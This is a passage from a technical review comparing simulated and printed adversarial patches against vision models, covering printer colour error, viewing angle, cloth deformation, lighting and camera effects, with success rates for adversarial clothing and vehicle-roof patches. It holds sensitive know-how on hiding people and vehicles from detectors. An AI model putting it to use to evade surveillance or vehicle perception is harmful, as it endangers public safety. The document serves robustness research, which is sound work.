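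The learned model's lead over EOT does not show that it had captured the printer's colours. Jan and colleagues passed the original picture through their network but added the noise afterwards, so the optimisation did not account for how a printer would distort the noise itself. They also tried real photographs of the prints in place of the network's imitations. If accurate colours explained the lead, the photographs should have done best, but they reached only 84%. A second version of the network, whose imitations were closer to real photographs, reached 85%. Jan and colleagues suggest that the cruder imitations had lost more of the original picture's features, which made them easier to attack. The differences are only six or seven pictures out of 102, so the ranking is uncertain, but it does not support the idea that better colour modelling helped.

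Changing the printer had a clearer effect. When Jan and colleagues printed the same altered pictures on a Xerox laser printer instead of an inkjet, success rose from 78% to 91% for the EOT pictures and from 91% to 97% for those from the learned model, even though the network had learned from inkjet prints. The EOT gap between the digital and printed tests shrank from 22 points to 9 with no change to the attack. They credit the laser printer's higher resolution (1,600 dots per inch against 600). The printers presumably had different gamuts too, so the comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from finer detail and how much from colour.

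### 216 colours on one printer

Shrestha and colleagues printed a chart of 216 colours, scanned it, straightened the scan using markers at the corners, and compared each printed square with the colour in the file.

They calculated the errors in CIELAB, a colour system that describes a colour by its lightness (*L*) and its position on a green-to-red scale (*a*) and a blue-to-yellow scale (*b*). Its designers intended equal distances in it to look about equally large to people, which is not true of red, green and blue values. Chroma is a colour's distance from grey,

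*C* = √(*a*² + *b*²).

A vivid orange-red with *a* = 60 and *b* = 45 has a chroma of 75. If it prints with *a* = 32 and *b* = 24, its chroma falls to 40, making it duller, but its hue is unchanged because *b* is still three quarters of *a*.

CIEDE2000 is a formula for the overall difference between two CIELAB colours. It weighs differences in lightness, chroma and hue separately, because people are more sensitive to some than to others. A value of 0 means the colours are identical, and a value of about 1 is close to the smallest difference people can see between two colours side by side.

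The median CIEDE2000 error of the 216 printed colours was 14.4, and one colour in twenty was off by 24.9 or more. Mean chroma, or vividness, fell by about 46%, from 60.1 in the file to 32.7 in print. People can easily see errors of this size, but CIEDE2000 is based on human vision, and a detector may ignore a shift that people find obvious or react to one they barely notice. The chart covers only one printer and one material, and the measured errors include any that the scanner added.

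The printer can make every colour on a measured list, but only when the file contains the value that produced that colour on the chart. If someone puts the dull printed orange-red into a new file, it may print duller still. Jan and colleagues saw a similar effect when they printed and photographed 30 pictures, then did the same to the resulting photographs twice more. On a measure of structural similarity where 1 means identical to the original, the pictures scored 0.69 after one round, 0.54 after two and 0.49 after three. Ink, blur and the camera all contributed to that decline.

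### Two patches with different palettes

Shrestha and colleagues then asked how much an attacker loses by using only colours the printer can make. They optimised two patches and kept seventeen settings the same, including the size, the number of steps, the training pictures and the models under attack. The first patch drew its colours from an evenly spaced grid of RGB values, as is common in such work. The second could use only eight colours, which the software had condensed from the measured chart. The median CIEDE2000 distance from a patch's colours to the nearest printable colour was 8.0 for the first patch and 0 for the second.

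Both patches were two metres square, and software pasted them onto vehicle roofs in aerial pictures from a game engine. Shrestha and colleagues optimised them against one detector and one segmentation model, which labels every pixel instead of drawing boxes, then tested them on eleven models. Six were segmentation models with a fixed list of classes. Another, CLIPSeg, is an open-vocabulary segmentation model, which segments whatever a text prompt describes. They gave it three prompts, making thirteen test conditions. With the prompt "a vehicle seen from above", CLIPSeg found no vehicles even without a patch, so they could not calculate a success rate for that condition.

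The control was a plain cargo marking of the same size. The optimisation ran from three random starting points (seeds) for each palette. The table gives average attack success rates, and a palette counts as better only if each of its three runs had a higher success rate than all three runs of the other.

| Model | Control | Grid palette | Measured palette | Better palette |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLabv3-R101 (segmentation) | 17.3% | 65.5% | 77.5% | measured |
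| SegFormer-B0 (segmentation) | 0.1% | 10.6% | 14.7% | measured |
| SegFormer-B2 (segmentation) | 0.0% | 1.2% | 1.7% | measured |
| FCN-R50 (segmentation) | 1.2% | 18.7% | 21.3% | unresolved |
| UPerNet-ConvNeXt-T (segmentation) | 1.0% | 5.0% | 6.0% | unresolved |
| UPerNet-Swin-T (segmentation) | 0.3% | 3.7% | 3.5% | unresolved |
| CLIPSeg, "a car" | 32.6% | 55.3% | 43.4% | grid |
| CLIPSeg, "a parked car" | 37.0% | 53.6% | 41.4% | grid |
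| FCOS (detector) | 4.9% | 6.6% | 5.6% | grid |
| YOLOv8n (detector) | 3.7% | 6.2% | 4.4% | grid |
| RetinaNet (detector) | 3.4% | 5.4% | 5.1% | unresolved |
| Faster R-CNN (detector) | 1.1% | 3.4% | 2.7% | unresolved |

Both patches have the same control, so they differ by the same amount in raw and net success. Limiting the patch to printable colours raised its net success on three of the six fixed-class segmentation models, by 12 points on DeepLabv3-R101, about 4 on SegFormer-B0 and half a point on SegFormer-B2. It lowered net success by about 12 points on CLIPSeg and by 1 to 2 points on two of the four detectors. On Faster R-CNN the grid palette also did better in every run, but by 0.04 points, a difference Shrestha and colleagues treat as unresolved.

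The repeats mattered because the first run alone had put the measured palette ahead on all six fixed-class segmentation models. With only three runs per palette, chance would still separate the two palettes this cleanly on about one model in ten, or roughly one of the twelve rows. Seven rows separate clearly. The gain on DeepLabv3-R101 is the largest in the table, but that model found only 27% of the vehicles when no patch was present, so its success rates cover only about a quarter of the test set. On the detectors, the plain cargo marking accounted for much of either patch's raw success, leaving little net success for a palette to change.

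Another experiment in the same paper gave much worse results for printable patches. With a smaller patch, 1.2 metres square, success on SegFormer-B0 fell from 4.2% with unrestricted pixels to 0.1% when the patch had to meet all of the realism limits. Those limits also removed fine detail, forced smooth areas and kept the design close to the cargo marking, so the fall can't be attributed to the palette.

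All of these patches were tested as digital files. The paired experiment measures how much an attacker loses or gains by designing a patch within the printer's colours from the start. It does not measure the effect of a printer shifting the colours of a patch designed with the full grid, which is how colour error would widen the gap between a pasted and a printed test.

### Dull colours and few colours

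Shrestha and colleagues thought the gains might have come from the duller printable colours or the small size of the measured palette, since either restriction could have kept the optimiser from adding detail that a distant camera can't resolve. They tested this with eleven more patches against SegFormer-B0, all with the same seventeen settings. One used the measured palette again and succeeded on 15.1% of vehicles.

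Making the eight measured colours more vivid barely changed the success rate, which was 14.6% when mean chroma was raised from 32.8 to 47.7 and 14.2% when it was raised to 58.6. The grid palette's mean chroma, 54.6, lies within that range, so the measured palette's lower chroma can't explain why it beat the grid palette. Halving the original chroma to 16.4 reduced success to 10.3%.

The number of colours made no consistent difference either. Palettes of 3, 5, 16 and 32 colours, all taken from the same chart, had success rates of 11.0%, 11.9%, 10.7% and 12.6%. The eight-colour palette had a higher success rate than all four.

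Three further palettes kept the number of colours, the lightness and the intended chroma of the measured set, but replaced each hue with a random one. Their success rates were 3.5%, 11.3% and 13.6%. The standard deviation of these results is about 5 points, three times the variation between runs with the same palette. A palette's hues therefore mattered more than the number or vividness of its colours. Shrestha and colleagues leave open why the measured hues suited this model. They ran each palette once, on a single model, and estimate that such runs can resolve differences of roughly 4 points or more. The fall to 3.5% far exceeds that threshold, but most of the other differences do not reach it.

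The result suggests that a printer that turns blues towards purple might harm a patch more than one that only dulls every colour. But the optimiser could adapt each patch to its palette, whereas printing changes a patch's colours after optimisation has ended. Extra or missing chroma could therefore still harm a printed patch.

### Colour and the rest of the gap

Colour error alone does not account for the lost success in these experiments. The clearest evidence comes from Jan and colleagues' EOT pictures, which they prepared only for rotation, scaling and shifting. None of those changes imitates the effect of printing on colour, yet the preparation raised success on paper from 0% to 78%. If wrong colours had been enough to ruin the noise, this preparation should not have helped. EOT may have helped by producing coarser and stronger patterns, which also tolerate colour errors better, but the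 damage would then still depend on the pattern as well as the printer. It is uncertain how far the result applies to patches, which may use much stronger colours than faint noise.

The paired experiment supports the same conclusion, since an attacker who stays within the gamut can do as well as one who doesn't, at least in simulation and against some models. Shrestha and colleagues also photographed a printed decal on model cars, but took too few pictures to tell whether it worked as well as it had in simulation.

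Measuring colour's share of the drop in success directly would take a third test. An experimenter would paste the patch into a set of photographs in its original colours, paste it again in the colours measured from its own print, and then photograph the print in the same scenes. If the success rates were 70%, 60% and 40%, colour would account for 10 of the 30 percentage points lost, and placement, light, the camera and whatever else the pasted versions left out would account for the other 20. Colour's share would probably differ between models, because the same change of palette helped against DeepLabv3-R101 and hurt against CLIPSeg.

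## Viewing angle, bending and occlusion

A flat printed patch looks narrower when viewed at an angle, an effect called foreshortening. Its apparent width shrinks with the cosine of the angle, to 87% at 30 degrees, 71% at 45, 50% at 60 and 26% at 75. A patch that covers 40 by 40 pixels when it faces the camera covers roughly 20 by 40 at 60 degrees, so the camera records the same pattern with half as many pixels.

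A square patch also stops looking square when it turns away from the camera. If a 40-centimetre patch hangs 4 metres from the camera and turns 60 degrees about its vertical centre line, one edge is about 3.83 metres away and the other 4.17, so the nearer edge looks about 9% taller.

Software can reproduce both effects with a homography, a mapping between two views of the same plane. It sends the point (*u*, *v*) in the patch file to the point (*x*, *y*) in the photograph:

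*x* = (*h*₁*u* + *h*₂*v* + *h*₃) / (*h*₇*u* + *h*₈*v* + 1),

*y* = (*h*₄*u* + *h*₅*v* + *h*₆) / (*h*₇*u* + *h*₈*v* + 1).

Each corner of the patch gives two equations, so four corners determine the eight numbers. If *h*₇ and *h*₈ are zero, the mapping can only shift, rotate, stretch and skew the patch. The division makes the nearer edge taller. A homography puts every printed dot in exactly the right place if the sheet is flat and rigid and the lens keeps straight lines straight, so it suits the road signs in *REAP*.

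Schack and colleagues isolated the effect of angle by turning one patch about three axes, by up to 90 degrees, once on paper and once in software. In both tests the patch kept its effect when they tilted it sideways or up and down by as much as 40 degrees, but lost it when they rotated it by more than 20 degrees in its own plane, like a picture hanging crooked. The two tests therefore agreed on the angles at which the patch failed, at least in this one indoor scene.

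The limit for in-plane rotation is low because turning a patch changes the pattern the model receives, even though all the patch's pixels stay in view. *Patch Attack Invariance* (2021) reports that patches optimised without any rotation came close to 100% success when upright, but their success rate fell as soon as they were turned. Schack and colleagues' patch was optimised with random rotations and still failed beyond 20 degrees.

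Printed patches on people also work best from the front. In *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026), 24-centimetre patches had consistently high success head-on and what the paper calls acceptable success at 30 degrees to either side. In the phone frames of *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, defences did worst against patches facing the camera, with AP 30 to 50% lower than at other angles.

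### One patch seen from many places

Yuan and Zhang's reconstruction method, AdvScene, can show in detail where a patch stops working. It uses 3D Gaussian splatting, which represents a real place as a cloud of small, soft-edged coloured blobs and adjusts them until images rendered from the cloud match photographs of the place. Yuan and Zhang then optimise a patch for one chosen view, the anchor view, and must transfer it from that single image into the cloud.

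The software recolours the blobs already on the object's surface and adds new ones to hold the patch's fine detail. It fits a plane to the surface under the patch and keeps the new blobs close to that plane, because a patch floating in front of the object might look right only from the anchor view. A penalty on changes outside the patch preserves the rest of the scene. The patch then stays fixed, and the software can render it from any position.

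For their comparison with printed patches, Yuan and Zhang took about 305 photographs of each of the seven scenes, which each contained one object, such as a stop sign, a laptop or a book. They estimated the camera's position for every photograph and rendered the reconstruction from there. For the flat overlay, software transformed the patch to match the view and placed it over a rendering of the clean scene. An attack succeeded if an image classifier gave the label the attacker had chosen, which a blank sheet would seldom cause by accident.

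| Distance and angle | Printed patch | Flat overlay | 3D reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m, 0–15° | 62.6% | 50.0% | 58.6% |
| Under 1 m, 15–45° | 30.2% | 57.7% | 31.7% |
| Under 1 m, over 45° | 0.2% | 59.9% | 0.0% |
| 1–3 m, 0–15° | 60.7% | 44.5% | 63.7% |
| 1–3 m, 15–45° | 49.0% | 47.2% | 53.4% |
| 1–3 m, over 45° | 66.9% | 55.6% | 61.6% |
| Over 3 m, 0–15° | 24.7% | 13.9% | 42.2% |
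| Over 3 m, 15–45° | 20.2% | 8.3% | 34.8% |
| All views | 45.3% | 51.7% | 46.0% |

The overlay overestimates the printed patch in some groups and underestimates it in others, so its errors largely cancel in the overall rate. In a simple average over the eight groups, the overlay missed the printed result by 19 points and the reconstruction missed it by 6. Beyond 3 metres, however, the reconstruction overestimated the printed patch by 15 to 17 points, a larger error than the overlay's underestimate, so Yuan and Zhang rely on the reconstruction only at near and medium distances.

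The 60-point error in close, steep views is hard to explain geometrically, since a correct homography would have narrowed the pasted patch as the angle narrowed the real one. If the error arose because the overlay looked front-facing, as Yuan and Zhang argue, it is stronger evidence against loosely fitted overlays than against homographies. Steep angles do not always make a patch less effective. Between 1 and 3 metres, the printed patches did slightly better beyond 45 degrees than head-on, perhaps because different objects dominate different groups.

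They then rendered 59 scenes of single objects and 28 driving scenes with traffic signs, changing one of nine camera settings at a time, for 2,457 views per scene. Attacks that had to produce a particular wrong label worked near the anchor view and failed quickly as the camera moved away. Attacks that only had to produce any error, or hide the object, worked over a wider range of views. In the driving scenes, the range of views that worked extended further to one side, because a car passes a sign on only one side.

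Rolling the camera did little harm. This does not necessarily contradict Schack and colleagues' 20-degree limit, because they turned the patch alone, whereas rolling the camera turns the patch and the object together.

In the same renderings, patches optimised without EOT had almost no success away from the anchor view. Patches optimised using only random cropping, rotation, scaling and perspective did nearly as well as those using the full set of random changes, while those using only blur, noise and compression had success rates close to zero. All of these results come from renderings. Yuan and Zhang tested printed patches on one classifier and no detectors, and their method leaves out shadows, changing light and anything that bends.

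### Surfaces that bend

A homography describes one plane, but on a shirt, parts of the pattern face different directions, some disappear into folds, and all of this changes as the wearer walks. Curvature matters even on a rigid surface. *Adversarial Sticker* (2021) compared printed face stickers planned with and without accounting for the curve of the cheek, and reports that ignoring the curve "greatly weakened" them as the wearer's head turned.

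*Physical Adversarial Attacks vs The Sim-to-Real Gap*, a blog post from Two Six Technologies, a company that works on such attacks, describes an optimised pattern of two-inch duct-tape squares that hid a person in simulation but failed when taped onto real clothes. The simulated squares always faced the camera, but the real ones followed the body and fell partly into shadow. Stiff cardboard squares also failed because they would not stay facing the camera. The post gives no success rates, and angle and light changed together, so their effects can't be separated.

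Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial T-shirt! Evading Person Detectors in A Physical World*, were the first, by their account, to build moving cloth into the design of a patch. They printed a checkerboard on a T-shirt, filmed people walking in it, and used a camera-calibration program to find the corners where the squares meet, up to 8 by 16 of them in each frame. Matching the corners between two frames shows how the cloth has moved. To fill in the cloth between the corners they used a thin-plate spline, which gives the sideways movement of any point *p* = (*x*, *y*) as

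Δ(*p*) = *a*₀ + *a*₁*x* + *a*₂*y* + Σ *c*ᵢ *U*(‖*p*ᵢ − *p*‖), with *U*(*r*) = *r*² log *r*.

A second equation of the same form gives the vertical movement. The first three terms shift, stretch or skew the whole pattern evenly. Each corner *p*ᵢ adds a bend of strength *c*ᵢ, and the software solves for all the coefficients so that the corners match their positions in the camera image. The cloth between the corners bends smoothly, like a thin metal sheet. The spline has no depth, so it can distort a pattern but can't hide part of it behind a fold.

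During optimisation, the software applied these measured distortions to the pattern along with the usual random changes. Xu and colleagues tested the result on 534 frames in which software put the pattern on the filmed shirts and on 928 frames of people wearing the printed shirt, with a decision threshold of 0.7 in both tests. For comparison, they made one shirt whose pattern was optimised without the cloth model and another with Thys and colleagues' patch, which was optimised as if it were flat.

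| Detector and design | Pasted | Worn | Gap | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2, flat patch | 24% | 18% | 6 points | 75% |
| YOLOv2, no cloth model | 48% | 37% | 11 points | 77% |
| YOLOv2, cloth model | 74% | 57% | 17 points | 77% |
| Faster R-CNN, flat patch | 22% | 14% | 8 points | 64% |
| Faster R-CNN, no cloth model | 34% | 26% | 8 points | 76% |
| Faster R-CNN, cloth model | 61% | 47% | 14 points | 77% |

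The cloth model produced a much better shirt, by 20 points on YOLOv2 when worn, but it did not close the gap. The worn shirts kept about three quarters of their pasted success with or without it. So the cloth model mattered for the design of the pattern, and whatever costs a shirt its last quarter seems to lie elsewhere. (Wu and colleagues, by contrast, got no benefit from modelling cloth.)

Xu and colleagues estimate the loss at around 10% in every filmed setting. That fits the indoor videos, where the YOLOv2 shirt reached 64%, but not the outdoor ones, where it reached 47%. The pasted frames came from the same scenes as the training videos, while some frames of the worn shirt came from new places with new people, so part of the gap reflects these differences in place and people.

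They also varied how smooth the pattern had to be. The smoother pattern they chose reached 74% in the pasted test and 57% when worn, while a less smooth one reached 82% and 51%. Choosing by the pasted test would therefore have favored the pattern that did worse when worn.

The worn shirt worked well within 20 degrees and 4 metres, but its success dropped sharply at 30 degrees. Foreshortening alone would narrow the pattern by only 13% at that angle. Xu and colleagues attribute the drop to the wearer's body, which already hides part of the pattern at 30 degrees.

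### Later tests on clothing

Designs since 2019 cover the whole outfit, so part of the pattern faces the camera from any side. In *Physically Realistic Sequence-Level Adversarial Clothing for Robust Human-Detection Evasion* (2025), Zhou, Chan and colleagues replaced the checkerboard with a neural network that simulates how cloth moves on a walking body. They varied the fabric from soft to stiff, rendered the clothes from all sides at steep downward angles, and printed a shirt, trousers and a hat. Their success rate is the average share of frames in which the detector, YOLOv3, misses the person. They also report the share of videos in which it never finds the person.

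| Design | Frames missed, rendered | Frames missed, worn | Never found, rendered | Never found, worn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 94.7% | 86.2% | 73.6% | 39.6% |
| Without the hat | 70.9% | 61.7% | 22.2% | 12.5% |
| Optimised frame by frame | 86.1% | 71.3% | 43.1% | 4.2% |
| Without cloth simulation | 58.3% | 56.6% | 13.9% | 2.1% |

The clothes designed without cloth simulation have the smallest gap per frame, 1.7 points, because they had already failed in the rendered test, where the cloth did move. A patch can therefore have a small gap and still be useless. The gap also depends on the measure. The full method lost 8.5 points when counted by frames and 34 when counted by whole videos, and the whole-video count is closer to what a guard watching a camera would care about.

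The gap also depended on the detector. When Zhou and colleagues ran five detectors on the same recordings, the worn clothes lost 4 points against YOLOX and 28 against Deformable DETR. Their tables include no ordinary clothes, so the detectors may have missed some frames for reasons other than the pattern. One rival design's success rate in renderings rose from 7% at a camera elevation of 40 degrees to 53% at 70 degrees, which suggests that the detector is less reliable at steep angles whatever the pattern.

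Wang, Long and colleagues (2026), in *AdvTiles*, did include a control, a random camouflage pattern, and its success rate in their renderings varied widely with the view. At 45 degrees, the random camouflage hid the wearer 14.1% of the time and the optimised camouflage 97.3%, a net success of 83 points. From the side, at 90 degrees, the optimised camouflage still hid the wearer 96.1% of the time, but the random camouflage did so 49.3% of the time, so net success was only 47 points. Distance also reduced net success more than raw success. Between 3 and 9 metres, raw success fell from 95.9% to 60.8%, and net success from 79 points to 29.

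Wang and colleagues simulated a body and clothes of fixed shape, with no moving folds, yet they report that the real clothes succeeded more than 90% of the time at most viewing angles around the full circle. This seems to conflict with Zhou and colleagues' finding that clothes designed without cloth simulation fail. The designs differ in many ways, and Wang and colleagues built their pattern from small tiles partly so that folding some of it away would leave the rest intact. Settling whether clothes must be designed with cloth simulation would require a comparison on the same garment.

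Other recent tests have controls but no matching pasted result. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images* (2026) tested clothes designed to fool detectors that use heat cameras, which worked in 80.1% of cases indoors and 76.9% outdoors. Random-pattern clothes on the same volunteers worked in 26.5% and 23.0%, so the adversarial clothes' advantage was about 54 points in both places, with no loss outdoors. *Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern* (2026) filmed five volunteers from every side at 2 to 15 metres, some in ordinary or random-pattern clothes. *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* (2025) tested clothes both digitally and on two actors turning in circles, but it scores the digital test in AP and the worn test in attack success rate.

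### Crooked placement, occlusion and borders

Experimenters have varied viewing angle and bending separately on printed patches, but the evidence on patches that sit slightly out of place comes from software. *Unified Adversarial Patch for Cross-modal Attacks in the Physical World* (2023), which tests a clothing patch made for more than one kind of camera, simulated this misplacement. The success rate was 64.2% with a shift of 3 pixels and 55.0% with a shift of 5. On a person 170 pixels tall, 5 pixels is about 5 centimetres, an easy error to make when sewing or pinning a patch to clothing. Face patches seem to tolerate very small shifts. In *Simultaneously Optimizing Perturbations and Positions for Black-box Adversarial Patch Attacks* (2022), a 2-pixel shift did not reduce success on one face-recognition model and reduced it by 0.72% on another.

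Studies have measured occlusion only partially. The 2023 clothing study also removed pieces of its patch in software, and success was 68.8% with 5% missing and 60.8% with 10% missing. *DePatch* uses random masks for the same purpose. But a missing piece leaves the shirt visible, whereas a real arm adds something that a detector may recognise as part of a person. Xu and colleagues covered their shirt with a hand and published pictures of the failures, but no success rate. Their shirt worked in 63% of frames on a person running in place and 32% on a person sitting. They attribute the difference to occlusion, though sitting also bends the cloth and changes the outline of the body.

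Digitally pasting a patch over a crossed arm inflates the patch's success rate because the whole pattern stays visible and the patch hides the arm, which might have helped the detector find the person. A control patch pasted in the same place hides the arm too, so subtracting its success rate corrects for the hidden arm but not for the fully visible pattern. Setting the mask *α* to zero over the arm avoids both errors, but someone then has to outline the arm in every photograph.

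The effect of borders is still disputed. The early layers of a detector respond strongly to abrupt changes, so the hard edge of a simple paste might itself help to hide a person. None of these studies isolates this effect. A simple test would be to paste the same patch and the same grey square twice, once with a hard edge and once with an edge blurred to match the photograph, and compare the net success.

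## Lighting and the camera

A printed patch gives off no light of its own. Each point on the paper reflects a fixed share of the light that reaches it, so the light leaving a matt print is

*I* = *r* × *L*,

where *r* is the share the paper reflects, between 0 and 1, and *L* is the strength of the light. Red, green and blue each have their own *r* and *L*. If a cloud halves the light, *I* halves all over the patch, and so does the difference between any two of its colours.

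Many pastes add or subtract a fixed amount of brightness instead. *We Can Always Catch You* (2021), a study of ways to detect patched objects, reports that prints came out darker than their files by about 30 on average, on the usual scale of 0 to 255. The paper imitates this by blurring the patch slightly and subtracting 30 from every red, green and blue value. Suppose a patch has stripes with values of 200 and 60. Subtracting 30 gives 170 and 30, which still differ by 140. A weaker light that lowered their average by the same 30 would give about 154 and 46, a difference of 108, so the subtraction leaves the patch with more contrast than it would have in dim light.

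Multiplying the pixel values simulates a change in lighting more accurately, but the factor has to be right. Cameras apply a tone curve, so the values they store aren't proportional to the light. In its simplest form, the curve raises the light intensity to the power 1/2.2, so halving the light multiplies the stored value by about 0.73. Software that halves the stored value simulates light less than a quarter as strong.

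Adding one number to every pixel, or multiplying every pixel by one number, does not reproduce a shadow across part of the patch. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* lists shadows and reflections among the variations that its random changes cover, but its method multiplies the whole patched image by one factor and adds another term.

Highlights are correctly modelled by adding light. Coated paper and plastic film reflect part of the light like a weak mirror, without absorbing any of it, so the formula becomes *I* = *r* × *L* + *h*, where *h* is the highlight. Under white light, *h* is about equal in all three channels and makes the colours paler. The highlight varies from point to point and moves when the camera moves. Where the sum exceeds what the sensor can record, the pixel turns white and that part of the pattern disappears.

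Coloured light weakens some colours of a patch more than others. The table shows the colours of a red stripe and a dark grey stripe under a strongly blue lamp and after a digital hue change, which moves every colour the same distance around the colour circle. Each cell gives the red, green and blue values.

| Invented figures | Red stripe | Grey stripe | Largest difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| White light | 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.7 |
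| Blue lamp of strength 0.1, 0.1, 1 | 0.08, 0.01, 0.1 | 0.01, 0.01, 0.1 | 0.07 |
| Digital hue change from red to blue | 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.7 |

The lamp nearly erases the boundary between the stripes, while the digital change turns the red stripe blue but leaves the boundary as strong as before.

### An indoor scene under a coloured lamp

Schack and colleagues compared physical and digital changes of this kind on one indoor scene containing a bottle, a cup, a potted plant in a vase, a tennis racket, a spoon and a picture of a person. They printed two patches on ordinary paper. The global patch, optimised against the detector YOLOv3, lay among the objects, and they scored it by mAP over the scene. They scored the local patch, optimised against YOLOv5, by the detector's confidence in the object the patch overlapped. They varied the patches' size, position and rotation and the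 light's brightness and hue, then made the same changes digitally with the global patch.

Size and position affected the two versions in similar ways, as angle had. Larger patches hid more objects in both versions, though the pasted patch had the stronger effect. Both worked better close to the target, and the pasted patch lost its effect about 400 pixels away.

Schack and colleagues raised the room light from 4 to 61 lux, which is still dim for a living room, and fixed the camera's exposure time so that the brighter scenes would overexpose. The printed global patch worked in weak light but lost its effect once parts of the image turned pure white, and the detector then did as well as with no patch. The pasted patch worked equally well at every brightness. Automatic exposure would have prevented much of the overexposure, so the result applies mainly to fixed settings and to scenes with very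 bright and very dark parts.

For most objects, the local patch worked better in brighter light. With the patch, the detector's confidence in the person fell from 0.63 at 4 lux to 0.01 at 61 lux. Its confidence in the tennis racket rose instead, from 0 at 6 lux to 0.71 at 61 lux. Schack and colleagues suggest that the local patch had fewer bright spots to overexpose. They report confidences without a patch only for normal light, so the light itself could have caused part of the drop in confidence for the person.

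Schack and colleagues changed the hue with a lamp of adjustable colour. Without a patch, the detector did about equally well under every colour. The printed global patch failed when the lamp's hue was between 200 and 300 degrees, roughly from blue to magenta, but changing the hue digitally disturbed the patch only slightly, between 150 and 200 degrees. They suspect that the detector reacts oddly to colours that are rare in its training pictures, which contain few red or violet scenes. The loss of contrast in the table above would also explain why the patch failed under blue light. They describe the local patch's results as very similar to the global patch's, but the local patch hid the plant best at 248 degrees, in the middle of the range where the global patch failed.

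They then tried to find digital settings to reproduce the lamp's effect. A small neural network took a photograph of the scene under coloured light and output four numbers (brightness, contrast, hue and saturation), which software applied to a photograph of the same scene in ordinary light. They used 23 photographs for training, 4 for validation and 1 for testing. The average squared error was 0.53. They had standardised the pictures beforehand, so if they computed the error on the standardised values, the best digital settings left about half of the variation in the image unexplained.

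This comparison produced their best-known figure, a discrepancy of up to 64%. Under one colour of the real lamp, the detector's mAP was 0.4, and in the digital imitation it was 0.14. The difference of 0.26 is about 64% of the physical mAP. The digital version therefore exaggerated how much the patch weakened the detector.

The share of the patch's effect that disappeared depends on the mAP without a patch, so the 64% does not measure it. If that mAP were 0.9, for example, the patch would have removed 0.5 under the lamp and 0.76 in the imitation, so about a third of its effect would be missing. The scene is also small. If all seven kinds of object count equally towards the mAP, each contributes about 0.14, and the difference in mAP amounts to roughly two objects that the detector found in one picture and missed in the other.

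One remedy is to measure the colours on site. *TRAP* (2026), which attacks models that control robots from camera images, prints a board of reference colours, photographs it where the attack will take place, and trains a small network to turn file colours into photographed ones. The network is applied to the patch before the patch is warped into the picture. It captures the combined effect of ink, lamp and camera, so a new lamp should require a new photograph of the board.

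Researchers can also simulate the light. *UNDREAM* (2025) connects patch optimisation to a game engine with adjustable lighting and weather, and reports that earlier datasets and simulators rarely let users control these settings. Such renderers can cast a shadow across a patch as they would across any other object.

Outdoor light may matter less for some attacks. *AdvSerial* (2026) reports physical tests against pedestrian detectors with elevated, downward-looking cameras. A preliminary analysis found no significant difference in success between indoor and outdoor scenes, so the paper averages the two sets of results. But the indoor cameras hung at 3 metres and the outdoor ones at 5, so the effects of light and height could have cancelled each other out.

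### Inside the camera

The camera sets its exposure from the brightness of the whole scene, so someone standing against a bright sky comes out dark, and so does the patch on her chest. The lens blurs the image slightly, and many cameras have a filter that blurs it further to prevent false patterns. Each point on the sensor averages the light that lands on it, usually through a filter that passes only red, green or blue. Software then estimates the two missing colours from neighbouring points. The sensor also adds random noise, most visibly in weak light.

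The camera's software then multiplies the three colour channels by different amounts so that white objects look white, a step called white balance. It removes noise, applies the tone curve, sharpens edges and compresses the file. Compression usually stores colour more coarsely than brightness, which blurs fine coloured detail again.

Pasting skips all of these steps, so it also leaves out a patch's effect on the rest of the photograph. A large white print can make the camera shorten the exposure, and a large orange one can shift the white balance. Either change affects how the person looks as well as the patch.

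*Brightness-Restricted Adversarial Attack Patch* compares a patch with two altered copies. Shifting the patch's colours barely changed its success rate against a classifier, while blurring it over 3 by 3 pixels reduced the rate significantly. The colour shift kept the patch's texture intact, which a coloured lamp may not do, so the result does not contradict Schack and colleagues.

*Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* measures camera noise by photographing an unchanged laboratory scene four times at 30-second intervals with a smartphone, a stereo camera and a dashboard camera. On average, 78% of the pixels changed from one photograph to the next. The paper also reports that 99% of pixels differed between pasted and printed versions of the same patches, and attributes the difference to printing. Since most pixels change even without printing,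 these counts are little help in working out how much the printer contributed. They also include pixels that change by a single step out of 255, which may well have no effect on a detector.

In the same study, the gap varied with the model and the attack. Pasted patches lowered YOLOv3's average confidence from 0.96 to 0.55, while the same patches printed as stickers lowered it only to 0.88. On Faster R-CNN, with a different attack, confidence fell from 0.98 to 0.77 for the pasted patches and to 0.93 for the stickers. The stickers had about a fifth of the pasted patches' effect on YOLOv3 and about a quarter on Faster R-CNN. All of these pictures came from one camera, half a metre from the object.

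### The sampling limit

Suppose a patch file is *R* pixels wide and the print is *s* metres wide. Each patch pixel then covers *s*/*R* metres of paper. If one pixel of the photograph covers *g* metres at the patch's distance, the number of patch pixels that share it, in each direction, is

*ρ* = *g* ÷ (*s*/*R*) = *Rg*/*s*.

Shrestha and colleagues use this formula for patches on vehicle roofs. Their patch has 256 pixels across 2.0 metres, and each image pixel covers 0.056 metres of ground, so *ρ* is 7.2. The whole patch occupies about 36 by 36 image pixels. About 51 patch pixels (7.2 × 7.2) blend into each image pixel, which averages away detail finer than 7.2 patch pixels. To record repeating stripes faithfully, the camera needs at least two image pixels for each light and dark pair, so a pair has to be more than 14 patch pixels wide, or about 11 centimetres. Shrestha and colleagues therefore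 blur the patch to this limit during optimisation, so that the optimiser can't rely on detail the camera will lose.

The same formula applies to patches on pedestrians. For the 300-pixel patch that spanned 40 image pixels, *ρ* is 7.5, and it doubles if the person stands twice as far from the camera.

A pasted patch has no more pixels than a printed one of the same size in the picture, so limited resolution alone does not create a gap between the two tests. The gap comes from how the software shrinks the pasted patch. Software that skips patch pixels keeps contrasts that a camera would average out. Even software that averages every pixel usually averages the stored values, whereas a sensor averages light. For example, a fine black-and-white checkerboard reflects half of the light on average, which the camera's tone curve stores as about 0.73. The software averages the stored values 0 and 1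 and gets 0.5, so the distant print looks lighter than the pasted patch.

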